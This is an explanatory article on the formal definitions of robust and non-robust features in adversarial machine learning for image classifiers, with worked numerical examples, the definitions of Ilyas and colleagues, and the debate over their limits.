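# Robust and non-robust features: formal definitions and theoretical models

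## Classifiers, small perturbations and the experiment behind the definitions

A non-robust feature is a pattern in the input that helps a classifier predict the correct label, but a very small, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse the pattern. A robust feature still predicts the label after such a change. Researchers introduced the two terms to explain why an image classifier can label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still fail on slightly altered copies that look the same to people. On this account, the classifier fails because some of the patterns it has learned are non-robust, even though they do predict the label.

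Work on the subject consists of definitions and mathematical models. The definitions specify when a pattern counts as predictive and when it counts as fragile. The models are small invented problems in which one can prove that ordinary training produces a classifier that depends on fragile patterns, while a modified kind of training does not.

### Inputs, labels and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a label y. For an image, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels in each colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Theorists mostly work with two labels, +1 and −1, because this keeps the algebra short. The classifier computes a score and returns its sign, so it is right exactly when the label times the score is positive. The pairs (x, y) come from a data distribution, a probability law for how often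 inputs and labels occur together. A training set is a finite sample from that distribution, and the classifier is tested on fresh samples.

The two-signal example is about the smallest distribution that can show the problem. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has two numbers: x1 is y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x2 is 0.2y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The label shifts x1 a long way, but the noise is just as large, so a classifier that predicts the sign of x1 is right 84.1% of the time. The label shifts x2 much less, but x2 has so little noise that its sign is right 99.997% of the time, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would use x2.

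The problem with faint signals first became widely known in image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it. To find one, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a given wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They could solve this optimisation problem only approximately, but for every network and every image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see.

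Random changes of the same size do not have this effect. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got half of them right. Their chosen changes, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. They also found that many adversarial examples made for one network fooled another network trained on entirely different images, so the weak spots could not all be accidents of a single training run.

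### How small is small?

The perturbation set, or threat model, is the set of changes that an imagined adversary may make to an input. The adversary knows the classifier and picks the worst allowed change for each input separately. Ideally, the set would contain only changes that preserve the true label, but nobody has a formula for that, so researchers nearly always use the set of all changes δ whose length is at most some budget ε.

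The length of a change can be measured in several ways. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For example, the change (0.3, −0.4) has ℓ2 norm 0.5 and ℓ∞ norm 0.4, so an adversary with a budget of 0.45 could make it under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the ℓ2 norm.

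The difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms is minor with two coordinates but large with thousands. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers each. If the adversary shifts every number by 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), the change has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift every number equally by little more than two brightness steps, or shift a single number by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Both budgets are conventional for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ is the usual one for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses these settings to compare 186 robust models.

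Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score, a weighted sum of the input numbers, to explain why such small changes can have an effect. If an adversary moves every coordinate by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score rises by nearly 1, although each coordinate contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Doubling the number of coordinates, with the same average weight size, doubles the effect but leaves the ℓ∞ norm of the change the same.

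An ℓ2 adversary does best by moving the input along the weight vector, which changes the score by ε times that vector's Euclidean length. In general, the largest possible change in the score is ε times the *dual norm* of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values against an ℓ∞ adversary and their Euclidean length against an ℓ2 one. Most proofs about linear classifiers in this field reduce to this fact. The effect can also be large in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable, raised the error rate to 99%.

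### Standard and adversarial training

Training adjusts a classifier's weights, which one writes together as θ, to make a loss L(x, y; θ) small. The loss is a number that is large when the classifier is wrong or unsure about an input. Standard training minimises its average over the data:

minimise over θ: E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here E stands for the average over the data distribution, which in practice means the average over the training set. Adversarial training puts the adversary inside the average:

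minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where Δ is the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this second formula the centre of the subject. Its inner part, the maximum over δ, is the problem of attacking a given network. Its outer part is the problem of finding a network that does well even so.

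Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from the original image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moving back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the perturbation set. The training procedure then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. Every update needs new attacks, so training this way takes a lot of computation.

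Each of the two kinds of training has a matching score. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share it gets right after the adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input. In the two-signal example, suppose the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The average of x2 is 0.2 on the correct side of zero, and the adversary can move it to 0.05 on the wrong side. The accuracy of the rule "answer with the sign of x2" then falls from 99.997% to 15.9%, far worse than guessing. Using the sign of x1 instead, accuracy falls only from 84.1% to 77.3%, so the x2 rule is better by standard accuracy but worse by robust accuracy.

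Real networks behave much the same way. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put a CIFAR-10 network through standard training and got 95.25% standard accuracy, and 0.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training of the same architecture gave 90.83% and 70.90%. (Figures like these come from running an attack, so strictly they are upper bounds: a stronger attack might find changes that the first one missed.)

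Robust accuracy has improved since 2017, but defended models are still less accurate on unaltered images than undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy at the harder budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The same model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best model without any such defence. Of the 98 models in that part of the comparison, 96 can be compared with a similar undefended architecture, and they lose an average of 7.6 percentage points of standard accuracy.

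### Where the words came from

That loss of accuracy led to the vocabulary of robust and non-robust features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary images when training data are scarce but reduces it when they are plentiful. The improvement is what one might expect, since adversarial training amounts to showing the network more, and harder, examples. To explain the reduction, they invented a classification problem with one strong signal and many faint ones, and proved that very high standard accuracy on it rules out high robust accuracy. They called the strong signal a "robust feature" and the faint ones "non-robust features". At that point the terms referred to particular coordinates of this one artificial problem.

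A year later, Ilyas and colleagues, an overlapping group, made the much bolder claim that ordinary image datasets contain many non-robust features, that networks learn these features because they help predict labels, and that altering them produces adversarial examples. This claim required definitions that apply to any data, as well as evidence. The best-known evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels.

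They began with a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. For each training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to alter the image until the network assigned it to that class, keeping the ℓ2 norm of the change to at most 0.5. They then changed the image's label to the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat to a person might now be labeled "deer". They trained a new network on these altered, relabeled images, again with standard training, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

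They chose the targets in two ways. In one version each image got a random target, so what a person sees had almost no connection to the new label. In the other the target was always the next class in the list, so all the cats were labeled "deer". The second version is the harsher test, because what a person sees predicts the new label perfectly. A network that learned "things that look like cats are deer" would do well in training and get nearly everything wrong on ordinary photographs.

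The same group also ran both versions on a cut-down ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish, and allowed larger perturbations. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

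Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. So the second network could still recognise real cats a good part of the time, even though it was trained only on images that a person would call mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the tiny alterations carried real information about the target class, of a kind that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

As a control, they made the alterations with an adversarially trained network in place of the ordinary one. A new network trained on the fixed-rule version of this data scored only 5.8% on the correct test labels. It scored 65.5% when they shifted the test labels by the same rule, so it had learned to label cats as "deer". Small changes seldom alter an adversarially trained network's answer, so these alterations contained little for the new network to learn.

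Other groups have reproduced the result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. The second figure is much lower than the original but well above chance. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five sets of small medical images. The second network reached 59.24% on tissue slides in nine classes, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest images with or without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

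### What a definition has to settle

The claim that the altered images contained "fragile patterns" is hard to make precise, partly because "pattern" could mean several things. It could be the output of one unit inside a network, a direction in the network's last layer, or any function of the pixels, including functions no network has ever computed. A broader definition includes more fragile patterns, some of which will have nothing to do with why networks fail.

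Whether a feature is robust or fragile depends on which changes the adversary is allowed to make. In the two-signal example, x2 is useless against an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 but still useful against one of 0.05. Photographs can be changed in many more ways. For example, an adversary might rotate the picture slightly and leave the brightness values otherwise alone. Researchers chose the usual sets of allowed changes largely for convenience.

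It is hardest to explain why standard training would rely on fragile patterns when robust ones are available. In the two-signal example, the fragile signal is the more accurate of the two. The reason is less clear for photographs. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of every picture predicted its training label, and the loss did not favour subtler patterns. The network still learned enough from the invisible alterations to classify 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

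## Useful, robustly useful and non-robust features defined

Ilyas and colleagues took a very wide view of what a pattern is. In their framework a feature is any function f that takes an input and returns a real number. The brightness of one pixel is a feature, and so is the output of a unit deep inside a network, or a score for how furry the animal in a picture looks. They shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data distribution:

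E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)²] = 1

Without the scaling, multiplying a feature by two would double its score. The shift matters when one label is more common than the other, because a function that always returned the more common label would agree with the true label more often than not, even though it ignores the input.

### The three definitions

For a number ρ greater than zero, a feature is *ρ-useful* if

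E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label and negative when the signs differ, so the left-hand side, the feature's usefulness, measures how well the two agree on average. Usefulness is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the feature always equals the label. If it is negative, the feature −f is useful instead. When the two labels are equally common, usefulness is the correlation coefficient between feature and label.

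Usefulness differs from accuracy because it gives larger feature values more weight. A feature that has the right sign on only 40% of inputs can still have a usefulness of 0.28 if its magnitude is about three times as large on those inputs as on the rest.

A feature is *γ-robustly useful* if it stays useful after an adversary has altered each input:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the adversary may make to the input x, and "inf" is the lowest value those changes can produce. The infimum is inside the average, so the adversary sees each input and its label and picks a separate change for each one. The left-hand side is the feature's robust usefulness. A useful feature is *robust* if the inequality holds for some γ greater than zero. Leaving the input alone is normally one of the allowed changes, so robust usefulness is never higher than usefulness.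 It can be far below −1 because the scaling only fixes the size of the feature's values on unaltered inputs.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ "bounded away from zero", but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its usefulness is clearly positive, though Ilyas and colleagues give no threshold. Its robust usefulness is negative, so under attack it is negatively correlated with the true label.

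Under these definitions, a feature whose robust usefulness is exactly zero is neither robust nor non-robust. It is not robust because that requires a γ above zero, and it is not non-robust because it satisfies the inequality with γ = 0. This happens when an adversary can erase a signal but cannot reverse it. For example, a feature might be positive for a mark found only in one class, negative for a mark found only in the other, and zero when neither mark is present. If the adversary can remove marks but not add them, the feature's robust usefulness is zero, because the attack can set the feature to zero but cannot make it point to the wrong class.

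Later papers mostly closed the gap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) and *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) use "non-robust" for every useful feature that is not robust. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) applies the term to useful features for which γ can only be zero or very close to it, "depending on context". The choice of definition seldom changes whether a feature counts as non-robust, but only the original wording distinguishes signals that an adversary can reverse from those it can only erase, which do less harm.

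### Linear features

For most functions, nobody can compute the infimum exactly. For linear functions it takes a few lines, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, set out in a published comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the inputs have mean zero, and let a be a list of weights, one for each input number. The linear feature with these weights is

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ

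where aᵀx is the weighted sum of the input numbers and ‖a‖_Σ is its root mean square over the data, that is, the square root of E[(aᵀx)²]. Dividing by ‖a‖_Σ gives the feature variance one.

Now let the adversary add a change δ of length at most ε. Because f is linear, the result splits into two parts:

y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·aᵀδ / ‖a‖_Σ

The change δ appears only in the second part, and the input x does not appear there at all. The adversary wants that part to be as negative as possible. The label's sign is no obstacle, because if δ is allowed then so is −δ. The most that a change of length ε can move aᵀδ is ε times the dual norm of the weights, written ‖a‖_*. So the second part can fall to −ε‖a‖_*/‖a‖_Σ and no lower, for every input. Taking the average gives

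robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

The subtracted term penalizes fragility. It is proportional to the budget and is large when the weights are large compared with the typical size of the sum they produce.

Multiplying through by ‖a‖_Σ shows that a linear feature is robust exactly when E[y·aᵀx] is greater than ε‖a‖_*. For a single input number with a weight of 1, the dual norm is 1, so the average of label times input must exceed the budget ε. Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed this threshold for ℓ∞ adversaries. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s and compared each pixel's weight with its correlation with the label. Standard training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a cut-off that depended on ε. When they used standard training on only a small enough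 set of strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

Goh used the formula to look for useful, non-robust features in real images, the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, which are the independent directions along which the images vary, ordered by how much they vary. Directions with finer detail were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both clearly useful and non-robust. Goh could still build such a feature by adding together many non-robust directions that were each nearly useless. A non-robust feature in image data may therefore be spread over many directions, which is one reason it is hard to picture.

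Nonlinear features have no exact formula, but a bound of the same form exists. Suppose a feature is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that its value changes by at most L times the length of the change in the input. Then an adversary with budget ε can lower y·f(x) by at most εL, so robust usefulness is at least usefulness minus εL. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) proved a more detailed version for features that are linear combinations of the units in a network's last hidden layer, assuming that the label equals the network's own output plus noise. They improved the robustness of trained networks without retraining by restricting them to the directions with the best scores.

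If such a bound is above zero, the feature is robust. A bound below zero does not settle whether the feature is robust, because L accounts for the steepest slope anywhere and the function may be much flatter near real data.

### The two-signal example

Each signal in the two-signal example is a linear feature with a single weight, so Goh's formula applies directly. The budget is again 0.25 in ℓ2.

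The signal x1 is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its mean square is 1 + 1 = 2 and its root mean square is 1.414. The average of y·x1 is 1, so the usefulness of x1 is 1/1.414 = 0.707, and the penalty is 0.25/1.414 = 0.177. The signal x2 is 0.2y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its mean square is 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.0425 and its root mean square is 0.206. The average of y·x2 is 0.2, so the usefulness of x2 is 0.2/0.206 = 0.970, but the penalty is 0.25/0.206 = 1.213.

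| Signal | Usefulness | Penalty | Robust usefulness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.707 | 0.177 | 0.530 | robust |
| x2 | 0.970 | 1.213 | −0.243 | useful, non-robust |

x2 is both the more predictive feature and the fragile one because it varies so little. The label stands out clearly from the noise, but a change of 0.25 is very large compared with the feature's usual range. At a budget of 0.2, x2 would have a robust usefulness of exactly zero, so it would be neither robustly useful nor non-robust under the definitions. At any smaller budget it would be robustly useful.

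The table also shows that robust usefulness depends on both how well a signal predicts the label and how easily an adversary can change it. Benz and colleagues argued that researchers should measure these separately, since a network can have low robust usefulness simply because it has learned little.

### From features to classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features. It predicts the sign of

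b + Σ w_f·f(x)

where the sum runs over the features the classifier uses, w_f is the weight on feature f, and b is a constant. In a deep network, the features are the units of the last hidden layer, and the final layer supplies the weights. To show what training does, they use the simplest loss that fits, the negative of the average of label times score:

loss = −E[ y·( b + Σ w_f·f(x) ) ]

If the two labels are equally common, the b term averages to zero and the loss becomes −Σ w_f·ρ_f, where ρ_f is the usefulness of feature f. Adding one unit of weight to a feature lowers the loss by that feature's usefulness. The loss does not depend on robust usefulness, so standard training does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful fragile one.

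Adversarial training with the same loss maximizes the robust usefulness of the whole weighted sum. In the two-signal example, we can work out both results by hand. The loss can fall without limit as the weights grow, so we require the squares of the two weights to add up to 1. The weights below apply to the scaled features.

| Classifier | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
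|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| x2 alone | 0 | 1 | 99.997% | 15.9% |
| Standard training | 0.59 | 0.81 | 99.5% | 68.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.99 | 0.15 | 88.7% | 80.1% |

Standard training puts most of the weight on x2, the fragile signal. The resulting classifier is a little less accurate than x2 alone because this loss rewards high scores as well as correct answers, which practical losses do much less. Adversarial training cuts the weight on x2 to 0.15, and the result is more robust than x1 alone. So using a non-robust feature can improve a classifier even under attack. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this by writing that adversarial training prevents the classifier from learning a useful but non-robust *combination* of features.

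### Why a sum can be more robust than its parts

The small weight on x2 pays off because of a general inequality. Take features f₁, …, f_k with robust usefulness γ₁, …, γ_k and weights w₁, …, w_k that are zero or positive. (If a weight is negative, replace the feature by its negative and use the robust usefulness of that.) Then

robust usefulness of Σ wᵢfᵢ ≥ Σ wᵢγᵢ

Here the sum itself is not rescaled to variance one, which would divide both sides by the same positive number.

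To prove it, let x be an input with label y, and let δ be any allowed change. For each feature, y·fᵢ(x + δ) is at least the lowest value the adversary could reach by attacking that feature alone. Because wᵢ is not negative, multiplying by wᵢ keeps the inequality. Summing over the features then shows that the total score after the change δ is at least the weighted sum of those separate lowest values. This holds for every δ, including the worst one, and averaging over the data gives the result.

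The two sides differ when no single change is worst for every feature at once. For example, the separate robust usefulness values of the two scaled signals add up to 0.530 − 0.243 = 0.288, but the robust usefulness of their sum with equal weights is 0.452. The adversary would have to use its whole budget on either x1 or x2 to do the full damage to that signal, so it can't do the full damage to both. An ℓ∞ adversary can move every coordinate by the full budget at the same time, which would make the two sides equal.

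It follows that any positive combination of robust features is robust, but a combination can also be robust when none of its parts are. Suppose the input had a third number x3, generated like x2 but with its own independent noise. Both x2 and x3 are non-robust. The label shifts their sum by 0.4, while an ℓ2 change of length 0.25 can move it by at most 0.25 × √2 = 0.354. The sum is therefore robust, with a robust usefulness of 0.114 after scaling. Goh pointed out that mixing a robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust.

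If standard training depends only on usefulness, then a training set in which only robust features predict the label should yield a robust classifier without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build such a training set. For each CIFAR-10 image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both, then gave the altered image the label of the image it matched. Standard training on this set produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy.

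When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new classifier had 42.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255 it had only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Their explanation for the drop is that many robust features contain useful non-robust ones, which standard training on the new images can learn again.

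An attacker makes a single change to the input of a classifier that sums features, whereas the definition of robust usefulness allows a separate worst-case change for each feature. Mouton and colleagues, who extended the definitions to more than two classes, instead use the one change that most increases the loss of the whole network, and call a feature robust if it still correlates with its class after that change. In the two-signal example, this rule can give a different result from the original definition. The worst change against the adversarially trained classifier in the table above moves x1 by 0.172 and x2 by 0.181. Since the label shifts x2 by 0.2, x2 keeps a small positive correlation of 0.09 and would count as robust. In the classifier from standard training, x2 would count as non-robust, because the attack moves it by 0.249.

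### Adversarial examples that use no such feature

The definitions describe one way a classifier can fail. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim it is the only way, although the title of their paper suggests it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples of another kind. The attack changes an image so that one CIFAR-10 network gives a chosen wrong answer, while ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points, still give the right one. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the resulting images fooled a freshly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

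Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with wrong labels, giving every image the label of the next class. A new network trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. One trained on images from the new attack classified 2.5% correctly, well below chance. The new attack's alterations fooled the original network without containing anything that helps to classify real photographs.

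Vulnerability can also come from the training process. Nakkiran made a data set of all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple linear rule separates the two colours and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a network was trained until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its output on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so fitting the wrong labels probably caused the vulnerability.

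In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They claimed that some adversarial examples come from features that do predict the label, so fixing the bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples. They added that the data are not solely responsible, because a data set may contain a useful non-robust feature that only some network architectures can learn.

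Researchers did not know how common each kind was when Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to tell them apart in January 2026. For each network under attack, they trained four more copies from different random starting points and averaged the copies' predictions. If an alteration changes that average about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class, they conclude that the attack used features of the data. If the average hardly changes, they call the altered image an "adversarial bug".

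For a CIFAR-10 network after standard training, 39.6% of successful attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 moved the copies' average less than a tenth as much as a real swap did. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. Apparently, a small budget is often enough to exploit a quirk of one network, while a larger one lets the attacker change features that all the copies have learned. Adversarial training raised the budget needed for either kind of attack.

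The measure assumes that copies of a network learn the same features. It will misclassify an attack as a bug if the attack exploits a predictive feature that only one copy learned, and as a feature if the attack exploits a flaw that all the copies share because of their common architecture. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for some architectures and data sets, and they think bugs and features lie on a continuous spectrum.

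## How the verdict depends on the functions allowed, the scaling and the labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from inputs to numbers, which includes some functions that nobody would call fragile signals. Goh built two useful, non-robust features from the truck and frog images of CIFAR-10, but only one is the kind the definition was meant to pick out.

### Pooled signals and contaminated signals

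Goh built the pooled feature by adding up every singular vector of the data whose robustness fell below a threshold, after giving each one a sign so that it pointed towards the correct label. To see why this works, suppose the input contains 400 numbers, each equal to 0.01y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each number has a usefulness of only 0.1, and its sign matches the label 54% of the time. Their sum has a mean of 4y, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 2 because the independent noises partly cancel, so its usefulness is 0.894. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.25 can move each number by 0.0125. This shifts the sum by 5, which changes its mean from 4y to −y and gives it a robust usefulness of −0.224.

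The contaminated feature, Goh's mixture of a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, is stranger. To see how it arises, add a third number x3 to the two-signal example, this time pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and no connection to the label. Consider the feature

f = x1 + 10·x3

The average of y·f is 1, which comes entirely from x1. The mean square of f is 2 + 100 × 0.0025 = 2.25, so its root mean square is 1.5 and its usefulness is 1/1.5 = 0.667. The Euclidean length of the weights (1, 10) is 10.05, so the penalty is 0.25 × 10.05/1.5 = 1.675. The robust usefulness is 0.667 − 1.675, or about −1.01, far lower than that of x2.

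The adversary moves x1 by only 0.025 and x3 by 0.249, and the weight of 10 magnifies the change in x3. With a weight of only 4, as in x1 + 4·x3, robust usefulness is already slightly negative, although usefulness falls only from 0.707 to 0.700. All the predictive content of these features comes from x1, which is robust. Goh called this a flaw in the definition, since a feature can count as useful and non-robust even though its non-robust part does not predict the label.

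The feature g = x1 − 10·x3 has exactly the same scores as f, but f + g = 2·x1 is robust because the fragile parts cancel. This differs from the earlier example of two fragile signals with a robust sum, where each signal carried real information about the label. A classifier that adds f and g with equal weights is exactly as robust as one that uses x1 alone, although both of its features count as non-robust. Checking a classifier's features one at a time can therefore give the wrong idea of what it relies on.

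### The fixed-label experiment as a reply

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows contaminated features, but replied that their experiment with fixed wrong labels rules them out as an explanation of the results. The example above is small enough to check this by hand. The check is to attack every input with the full budget, swap its label, train a new classifier on the altered data, and test it on unaltered inputs with their original labels.

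Suppose the original classifier uses x2. The attack moves x2 by 0.25, so its average goes from 0.2 on the old label's side to 0.05 on the new label's side. The attack doesn't change x1, so x1 still points to the old label and away from the new one. The best classifier for the altered data is the sign of 20·x2 − x1. It classifies 98.3% of unaltered inputs correctly, although every label in its training set was wrong.

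Suppose the original classifier uses x1 + 10·x3. The attack makes x3 point to the new label, while x1 still points to the old one. The best classifier for the altered data is the sign of about 102·x3 − x1. On unaltered inputs, x3 is noise again and x1 has a negative weight, so the classifier is right only 42.4% of the time, worse than guessing.

On CIFAR-10, the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained under the fixed rule did far better than chance, so contaminated features can't be the whole explanation. Such features may still be present, but the network also learned fragile signals that predict the label by themselves.

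The argument depends on assigning target labels by a fixed rule, because with random target labels some robust signal can leak into the altered images. Engstrom and colleagues explained this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, attacked with a budget of 0.1. Random labels make the feature's correlation with the new label zero, and a small push towards the target then makes it slightly positive. Under the fixed rule the correlation starts at −1, so the same push cannot make it positive. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust linear features of the altered images. The classifier correctly labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-label set, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule set. The 23.5% figure is a lower bound on the leakage, since nonlinear robust features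 might leak more.

The definition still has this problem. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that the definition doesn't exactly match the intuitive notion of a non-robust feature, and they left a better one to future work. One possible fix is to subtract from a feature everything that robust features can account for, then check whether the remainder still predicts the label. For x1 + 10·x3, the remainder is noise. But this requires knowing all the robust features, and nobody can list them all when a feature can be any function of 3,072 numbers.

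### Scale and shift

Scaling a feature to variance one multiplies its usefulness and its robust usefulness by the same positive number, so it never changes the sign of either.

Scaling changes the features' usefulness values and their ranking. In the two-signal example, x1 would have a usefulness of 1 and x2 only 0.2 without scaling, but x2 ranks higher after scaling. The requirement that usefulness be "bounded away from zero" is also meaningless without a fixed scale, since multiplying a weak feature by a large enough number would get it past any threshold.

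Shifting a feature to mean zero has more serious effects when the classes are unequal. It rightly excludes constant functions, which would otherwise look useful, but it can also cause a good signal to be classed as non-robust. Suppose 90% of the labels are +1, x2 is 0.2y plus noise as before, and the budget is reduced to 0.1. The average of x2 is now 0.16, so the centred feature is x2 − 0.16. Its average product with the label is 0.2 − 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.072, which is less than the budget, so x2 counts as non-robust. Yet the sign of x2 still predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time under attack, because the adversary can only move the class averages from ±0.2 to ±0.1.

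The mean of the whole data set lies close to the average of the larger class, so a small change pushes many inputs of that class past it. Subtracting the midpoint between the two class averages instead of the mean would avoid this, and x2 would then count as robust. When the labels are equally common, the mean and the midpoint coincide, so the problem doesn't appear in the balanced examples that most papers use.

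### Correlation or accuracy

Because usefulness gives large feature values more weight, a feature can be useful even if its sign is nearly always wrong. Suppose y·f is 3 on 10% of inputs and −0.2 on the other 90%. The average is 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12, or 0.124 after scaling, so f is useful. But the sign of f matches the label on only 10% of inputs. The sign of −f is a much better predictor, with 90% accuracy, even though −f has negative usefulness.

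The two measures can disagree only to a limited extent. When the mean square is 1, a share p of the inputs can contribute at most √p to the average, so a feature with usefulness ρ must have the right sign on at least a share ρ² of the inputs. A usefulness above 1/√2 (about 0.707) therefore guarantees the right sign on more than half of them.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe use accuracy instead of correlation, partly because it extends easily to more than two classes. They call a feature ρ-useful if its sign matches the label on a fraction ρ of inputs, and simply "useful" if it does better than always guessing the most common label. A feature is γ-robust if its sign still matches the label on a fraction γ of inputs after the worst allowed change to each one. They consider a feature robust if γ is clearly above zero, because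 the adversary has then failed to drive its accuracy to zero.

The table compares the two approaches on the features from this section, all with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.707 | 0.530 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| x2 | 0.970 | −0.243 | 99.997% | 15.9% |
| Sum of 400 weak signals | 0.894 | −0.224 | 97.7% | 30.9% |
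| x1 + 10·x3 | 0.667 | −1.008 | 81.4% | 8.8% |

The last three features are all non-robust by correlation. By accuracy, x2 and the pooled sum would count as robust on a literal reading, because their accuracies of 15.9% and 30.9% are well above zero, though below the 50% expected from random guessing. The accuracy of x2 would fall to 0.1% only if the budget rose to about 0.35. The contaminated feature comes closest to failing the accuracy test, so switching to accuracy doesn't solve Goh's problem.

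Scaling a feature doesn't change its accuracy, but adding a constant can change it a great deal. The feature x2 + 1 is positive for practically every input, so its sign is right only half the time and it counts as useless, even though its value identifies the label almost perfectly.

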